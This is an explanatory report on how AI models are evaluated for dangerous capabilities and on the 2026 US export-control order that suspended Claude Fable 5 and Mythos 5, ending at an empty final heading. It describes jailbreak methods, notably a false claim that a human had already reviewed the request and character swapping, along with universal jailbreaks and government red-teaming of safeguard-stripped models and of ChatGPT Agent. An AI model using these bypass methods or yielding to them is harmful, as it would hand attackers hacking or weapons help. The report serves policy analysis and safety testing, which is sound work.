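# Government-coordinated dangerous-capability evaluations before restoring access to AI models

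## Background: who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and who decides on access

In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new AI models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for all users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had built a new safeguard and government researchers had tested it. The case raises the question of who may declare a withdrawn model safe to return, and on what evidence.

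These AI models take instructions in ordinary language and can answer technical questions or write working software. The most capable ones, known as frontier models, have skills that help security engineers and biologists but could also help criminals. Companies test for such skills before they sell a model, and since 2023 government bodies in Britain and the United States have tested for them too. The company usually decides on access with advice from the government testers, but in June 2026 the government gave an order instead.

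### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around the model stop people from using such capabilities.

Suppose a company sells access to a model that can take a description of a flaw in a mail server and write a working program that breaks in. The company adds a filter that blocks requests for such programs. A tester who tries only the filtered product will see refusals and may conclude that the model is harmless, although anyone who gets past the filter can still get the attack code. Testing only the unfiltered model shows how bad a filter failure would be, but not how likely one is. Whoever decides about access needs both results, because the harm from a weak filter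 depends on what the model can do without it.

That is why developers often give government testers a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) describes this as common at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, come close to the imaginary case. Anthropic put strong safeguards on Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of approved organisations for defensive security work.

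Capability testing takes several forms. The AI Safety Institute (2024), the British government's testing body, described automated question sets as broad but shallow, useful mainly for showing where to test further. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, it found that language models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or break its safeguards. Agent evaluations give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a longer task. Uplift studies compare what people can do with the model to what they could do with existing tools such as internet search.

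Uplift is the measure closest to what a decision-maker wants to know, but there is still no settled way to measure it. According to NIST, in late 2026 the US centre was asking for public comment on a draft guide to measuring uplift, with a February 2027 deadline.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI. The questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models still answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use. The accuracy scores measure capability and the willingness to answer reflects safeguards, but neither result shows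 that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill.

### Filters, jailbreaks and false positives

Developers call the filter in the imaginary case a safety classifier. It is a smaller AI system that scans requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice, and a less capable Anthropic model answers instead.

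Sorting requests is hard because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. A request to find security holes in a program might come from its owner or from a thief. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block clearly harmful and ambiguous requests, along with what it calls a safety margin of requests that are probably innocent but carry a small chance of harm. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and accepted that users would find this frustrating.

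Safeguards can considerably limit a model's legitimate uses. Some time after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Claude Opus 5, and so was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and CAISI had earlier found two simple jailbreaks, which Anthropic then patched. One was telling the model that a human had already reviewed the request, and the other was swapping characters in the text.

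Jailbreaks differ in what they give an attacker. Some only unblock answers within the safety margin, which are very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic ranks it as the most worrying kind. The scale is sensible, but Anthropic itself decides where the safety margin ends and real harm begins, and it has a commercial interest in how each jailbreak is classified. Outside testers are useful partly because they can dispute those classifications.

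Safeguards have become harder to break. In its first round of tests, in 2023, the British institute got past the protections on language models immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the British institute, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming that model before its launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The two results are not directly comparable, since the testers attacked different systems and measured different things. Anthropic expects that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak.

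If no safeguard is perfect, a safeguard evaluation can estimate how much effort a jailbreak takes and how much an attacker gains from it, but it cannot give a simple pass. Developers therefore layer several protections, an approach known as defence in depth. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers while people use it, and search past conversations for signs of misuse. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could run these searches.

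### Who can use a model, and whether anyone can take it back

Access to a model comes in levels, starting with the company's own staff. Government testers may get access next, sometimes to a version that is never released to customers. Trusted partners follow; these are organisations that may use a restricted model before the public or instead of it. Paying customers get access after that, and then everyone. Opening a model to a small group first and to more users later is called a staged release. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and delayed the wider release at the government's request.

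An outside order does not have to follow these levels of access. The June directive barred foreign nationals, including customers abroad and some of Anthropic's employees.

Whether a company can reverse a release depends on where the model runs. Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can close an account, replace a classifier or shut down the whole service. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day.

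Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone who downloads them can run a private copy, which the developer cannot switch off, and can remove the safeguards or retrain the model to ignore them. CAISI also tests these models. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. Officials can use the findings to warn users and inform policy, but not to recall a model. Decisions about restoring access therefore arise only for models that a company still hosts.

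### Who tests and who can give orders

The developer normally runs the largest share of the tests, chooses the safeguards and sets the release date. Many developers commit in advance to a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger particular safeguards or a halt. Under such a policy, if a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company might have to withhold it until certain protections are in place. The company writes the policy, can amend it, and runs most of the tests that show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

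CAISI is the main government tester in the United States. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025, the name it had during most of the events covered here. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This was probably because of a presidential order of 29 September, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The official duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and chemical weapons, and help with voluntary standards. They do not include the power to approve or block a model. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes remarks from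 2025 in which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described the idea as a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model, and added that "we're not going to regulate it".

The centre's position is also fragile. SecureWorld reported in May 2026 that the centre had no permanent legal standing, and that White House officials had pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job over his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. A month later, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). If that instruction stays in place, outsiders will often have to learn the centre's conclusions from the company whose model it tested.

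Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation inside a government department, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It gets access to leading models before release and tests both their capabilities and their safeguards. In 2024 it wrote that it was not a regulator, was not responsible for developers' release decisions, and did not aim to designate any system as "safe". A company can therefore truthfully say that UK AISI tested its model without the institute having certified the model as safe.

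The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, responsible for deciding which systems count as covered frontier models. These are models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The label does not give the agency a veto, since the order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance for new models. In August, the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

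The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, can compel a company to get an export licence for a named item by sending it a private notice called an is-informed letter. The letter can cover an item that was not previously controlled, and BIS can send it before publishing any rule. It did so with chip companies in 2022, weeks before it published new restrictions on exports to China. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that the items in these letters do not appear on the official control list and that the treatment is uneven.

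The US government also used export controls to stop Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that the directive came from the Commerce Department, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics about the security concern behind it. The government can therefore halt a model through BIS, whose job is trade control, while its specialist testers at CAISI can only report what they find. Both offices belong to Commerce, and the department said it expected them to work together. When Fable 5 came back, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, although he had said a year earlier that there would be no regulating.

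### Releasing, widening and restoring

People easily confuse three decisions about access, partly because the same tests feed into all of them.

When a model is first released, only the company and its testers have used it, so the evidence comes from test results and experience with earlier models. Frontier safety frameworks mostly address this stage, as does the June 2026 order, which invites developers to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

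When a company widens access to a model that some people already use, it can look at what those users asked for, which attacks it caught and how many harmless requests its classifiers blocked. It has to judge whether the next group of users brings risks that the safeguards cannot handle. A company can also widen access by subject. Fable 5 was already open to the public when Anthropic promised professional biologists separate access to its stronger biology capabilities, through better classifiers and checks on who is asking.

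When a model has been halted because of a known fault, evaluators can check only whether the repair fixes that fault, or they can check whether the safeguards as a whole are good enough, given that one has just failed. If they check only the repair, they may approve a model with other weaknesses that nobody has reported yet. But a broader review may hold the model to a stricter standard than it met at launch, or than its competitors meet now. Customers have also lost a tool they relied on, which adds pressure to move quickly.

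Who can restore access also depends on who ordered the halt. A company that paused its own model can restart it when its staff are satisfied. If the government has imposed export controls, fixing the model is not enough, and the company still needs the government to lift the controls or grant a licence. Restoring access and widening it can overlap, as they did with Mythos 5. The government approved the model's return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest of its partners in the US and abroad.

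## The testing agreements between AI companies and CAISI, 2024 to 2026

CAISI can test unreleased American models only because their developers have agreed to let it. The first agreements date from 29 August 2024, when the centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute's researchers would study how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. They also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the British institute.

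Anthropic had already let the UK institute test its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release, and the institute passed its results to its American counterpart, SC Media reported.

### From two companies to five

The Biden administration presented the 2024 agreements as building on its executive order on AI safety and on the companies' promises to the White House. The Trump administration kept the testing but justified it differently. In a statement on the institute's renaming in June 2025, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He still wanted the centre to evaluate new commercial systems and ensure they met national security standards.

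OpenAI and Anthropic later renegotiated their agreements. NIST has said the new versions reflect Lutnick's directions to the centre and the administration's AI Action Plan, but its announcement does not list the changed terms.

On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. SecureWorld described the five companies with agreements as all the major frontier labs in the United States, although Meta, which also builds large models, was not among them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for a White House that had prioritised rapid innovation to beat China. Officials now wanted to understand how powerful models could affect security before they reached the market.

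By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That number is hard to interpret because the agreements cover testing before release, testing after it and other research, and NIST did not break the total down by type or by company. NIST also did not say how often a finding led a developer to change something.

The Commerce Department soon removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported on 11 May that the link led to an error page and later to CAISI's website. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions about the removal. NIST has its own version of the announcement online, so the deletion probably did not mean the agreements had been cancelled.

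### What happens in a joint test

OpenAI and Anthropic published the fullest descriptions of the testing on 12 September 2025, in separate accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI.

At the start of a test, the company gives testers much more than an ordinary customer gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes supplying models at several levels of protection, from no safeguards to the full set. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The unprotected versions also let them measure what the model could do and judge how harmful its answers were. Anthropic also gave testers a record of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on prohibited requests, documents on the design of its safeguards and the scores that its classifiers gave to their attempts.

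OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers received prototypes of unreleased safeguards and model versions with certain guardrails removed. They could read the written reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts so the testers could keep attacking without losing access.

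Real attackers have none of these advantages, so most criminals may be unable to exploit a weakness that government testers find, as OpenAI pointed out about some of UK AISI's findings. The testers' advantages also make a clean result more informative, because a safeguard that holds against people who have seen its design will probably hold against attackers who haven't.

CAISI's team for the OpenAI work combined specialists in conventional cybersecurity and in AI agent security, while UK AISI's team combined red-teamers and biosecurity experts. Evaluators from other US agencies can also take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. OpenAI says CAISI's tests have covered hacking, chemical and biological risks, and other national security matters.

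NIST has confirmed that the agreements support testing in classified settings, but it has not confirmed which evaluations took place there. A test whose questions draw on secret knowledge about weapons would be an obvious candidate. The classified hacking benchmark that the June 2026 executive order assigned to the NSA and other agencies is separate from this testing.

The testers then send their findings to the developer, which fixes the problems and often gives them the new version to attack. UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle between May and August 2025, meeting about once a week. Anthropic and its government testers were in touch daily during critical phases. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

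Under the agreements, the company still decides whether to release a model. NIST describes the results of the agreements as "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding of AI within government. A developer can launch a model despite a worrying report from CAISI, although officials would know which findings it had ignored.

### What the testers found in 2025

The best documented flaws were in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and carry out tasks for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked. The team attacked the released product in July 2025 and found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites where the user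 was logged in.

CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other parts of OpenAI's design seemed to block any exploit. After more work, it built a complete attack that succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The repair was fast, but early access had not been enough to catch the flaws, and customers were already using the product when CAISI found them. Short reviews can also underestimate flaws. A team that had stopped after its first analysis would have reported the two bugs as harmless.

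UK AISI instead tested the safeguards meant to keep people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. It looked for universal jailbreaks and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful material pass in or out without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by further training its classifiers. It did not say how long these changes took.

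By the end of the most intense period, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become much stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks on the full system, but only by using sophisticated techniques and setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that an ordinary attacker who set off that many flags would probably lose the account before finishing. The safeguards therefore depend partly on account bans, which UK AISI's testers did not face. Someone who can keep opening new accounts might get further than OpenAI suggests.

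Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's safety classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after those models went on sale. Anthropic described five kinds of weakness and mentioned universal jailbreaks in describing three of them.

Anthropic patched some flaws individually. For one universal jailbreak, it decided that a patch would leave related attacks open, so it restructured its safeguards instead. A patch would still have passed a retest that used only the reported jailbreak. Testers had recently found another universal jailbreak with software that improves attacks automatically, and Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defences when it published its account. It did not give the total number of flaws or say how long any repair took.

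Both companies had an interest in reporting problems that had been found and solved, and the government bodies added little detail. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the specifics. UK AISI did the same. The government bodies' endorsement makes it unlikely that the companies misdescribed the main findings, but it does not show what the companies left out, such as flaws they decided not to fix.

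### The halt to CAISI's public reports

CAISI had been publishing some assessments under its own name, notably of Chinese models. According to NIST, one found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones.

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who gave the instruction. The pause was to last while the administration carried out the executive order of 2 June. According to the Journal, the pause came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for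 cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials objected that the executive order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

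The timing mattered for Anthropic's models. The halt was already in place when CAISI tested the new safeguard for Fable 5 later that month.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter dated 30 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. The full text is in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and the people who design tests for AI models. He also said that CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had allowed American businesses to avoid unsafe products.

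Budd supported the NSA's role in the security work, asked for the NSA and CAISI to work together, and wanted CAISI to publish "to the extent possible". This modest request addresses much of the case for secrecy. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers choose their tools, and an account of an unrepaired flaw could help them more. But in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described flaws in general terms after fixing them, and CAISI could do the same instead of leaving the description to the company it had tested.

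One assessment did appear after the halt. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, the American and British institutes jointly assessed another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

The evaluators gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in part of Google's Chrome browser. The model had to turn each vulnerability into a working attack and received credit for partial progress. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. But it never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

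The evaluators also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network with no active defenders, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts. The evaluators had disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed American models, so the comparison measures only capability.

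The study shows that the halt had at least one exception, for a Chinese model that anyone would soon be able to download. It also made results for American models public, though only for comparison with the Chinese one.

The centre had not resumed regular publication by 8 November 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent director. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. The centre has continued to release some other material, such as the draft guide to measuring uplift, but this does not replace test results on particular models.

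Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

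Cairncross was leaving the government. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reported on 19 November that he had lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security. He was one of the people behind the halt, but his departure does not by itself lift the instruction.

### What the agreements left out

Companies signed the agreements voluntarily. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the 2024 memoranda were not legally binding. When the White House was considering a review system for new models in May 2026, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make such reviews mandatory. They recommended a voluntary system built on the existing tools of CAISI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A voluntary system is quick to set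 up and encourages companies to share sensitive material they might otherwise fight to protect, but it does not cover developers that choose not to take part.

NIST's announcements also set no threshold for how capable a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards, or for how much effort a jailbreak must take before a safeguard counts as good enough. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time and OpenAI fixed the flaws, but no published standard specifies whether a 5% success rate would also have required a repair. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards.

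Neither its official duties nor the agreements gave CAISI the power to halt a release. If a company refused to fix a serious flaw, the centre could only warn other parts of the government.

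## The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, CAISI's parent department, Commerce, stopped it with a private letter under export law.

### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested it and found a jailbreak that they believed gave users information useful for a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how the finding then reached the government.

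On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another topic. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos models because hackers might use them against the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

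On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models on the market could do the same things. A letter signed by Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. It immediately required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, or face criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by 10 pm.

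The two sides disagree about what happened in those hours. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the administration, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that officials saw Fable 5 as an export threat. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic spent its 90 minutes arguing that there was nothing serious to fix.

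The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. According to The Washington Post, whose reporting Herrera and Nolan summarise, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

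Such worries would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, even though Amazon's jailbreak concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. If so, repairing those safeguards dealt with only part of the problem.

### Why a ban on foreign nationals shut out everyone

The order applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they were. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check the legal status of every user, but it had no reliable way to do so that evening.

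Checking users at login would not have been enough, because many customers reach a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the restriction could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to the models. For example, if an American company builds Fable 5 into its coding software, Anthropic can see the company's account but may not know that a programmer in Toronto typed the question.

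The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring Anthropic's foreign staff from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order therefore interrupted one of the few outside bodies that could have told officials how serious the problem was. Other allies had been using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "baffling" because the same government had been loosening controls on advanced chips for China.

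### How the letter worked

An American exporter normally checks whether its product is on the government's control list and whether the destination requires a licence. If so, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. BIS can also send the exporter an "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence whether or not the product is on the list and takes effect without public notice or comment.

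Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* described this type of export control as familiar from the chip trade, but called the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

In theory, Anthropic could have applied for a licence. But one of the rules behind the letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, sets a presumption of denial for such applications. Anthropic's realistic option for restoring access was to persuade the Commerce Department to narrow or withdraw the requirement. The department had published no criteria for doing that with an AI model.

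The letter became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it. It cited two legal grounds.

One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The same section, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires the president to set up a regular process in which several departments identify those technologies. Four members of the US House of Representatives asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process before it controlled the two models.

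S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told Congress that the order had gone through no interagency review and did not need one. He said is-informed letters do not necessarily follow the process for licence applications. This is a reasonable answer for the letter's other legal ground, which lets BIS notify a company directly, but a weaker one for the emerging-technology ground, unless the departments had already identified models of this kind.

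The other ground was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which concerns foreign military intelligence. BIS can use it when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The rule defines both terms narrowly. The users are the intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of armed services, such as Russia's GRU. The uses are activities such as developing, operating or repairing items on certain military control lists in support of those organisations.

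Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis. The government could reply that the rule covers diversion, and that a GRU officer can open an account from another country under a false name. That would justify extending the control beyond the listed countries, but it is harder to see how it justifies barring Anthropic's own Canadian or British engineers, whose identities the company knows.

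### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both grounds also require that Anthropic exported or transferred something. When a user in Paris asks Fable 5 to check a program, the model's weights stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and the user receives text. Commerce treated that exchange as an export of the model.

For users inside the United States, the government relied on the concept of a deemed export, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether anything is released to a chatbot user in this sense. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, since it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

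BIS had also told cloud companies for years that its rules mostly did not cover remote use. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity is a service, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. The exception was for anyone who knew that the service would directly help certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

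In 2011 BIS considered whether cloud companies make a deemed export when their foreign technicians see controlled files that customers have stored. It decided that they do not, because the provider is not the exporter of those files. Export Law Blog criticized this reasoning, since someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology can make a deemed export without being an ordinary exporter. The opinion also helps Anthropic less than the 2009 opinion, because Fable 5 is the company's own technology and not a customer's file.

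The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with people who use a program on a remote server without downloading it. BIS again found no export of software. It added that "there may be export of technology in this context" but did not explain when. According to Mayer Brown, companies relied widely on all three opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

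None of them quite fits an AI model. In the 2009 case, customers ran programs on their own data and the provider could not see what they were running. Fable 5 generates the answer, which may contain technical information that the user did not have before. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations.

The best argument for the government, which Rozenshtein set out three days after the order, rests on this difference. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and he gives equipment and software for cyberattacks as an example. If Fable 5 explains to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the explanation may itself be controlled technology, in which case Anthropic has sent it abroad even though nobody outside the company has seen the weights.

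The argument is strong for some answers but weak for most. A contract summary, for example, does not help anyone build a hacking tool. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter controlled the models themselves and did not mention their outputs or name any item those outputs could help build.

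Commerce could also cite distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. But export rules already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Giving a foreign person in the US a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes so many queries that it is a better reason to limit bulk use than to cut off every user.

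The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the disputed power, passed the House in January 2026 and was still pending when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed new authority to regulate remote access. The House vote does not settle what the existing law means, since Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt, but together with the advisory opinions it makes Commerce's reading hard to defend.

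Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Herrera and Nolan also raised a possible free-speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. An export attorney found the government's case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, written for Centre Law Group. The attorney argued that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious response is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that access is an export, which is the point in dispute.

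Commerce had other options. Sanctions law already reaches some cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", a category that may include a chatbot's answers. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish a control for models above stated technical thresholds. Publishing a control would take longer than sending a letter, but every developer would know where the limit was.

### What evaluation came before the order

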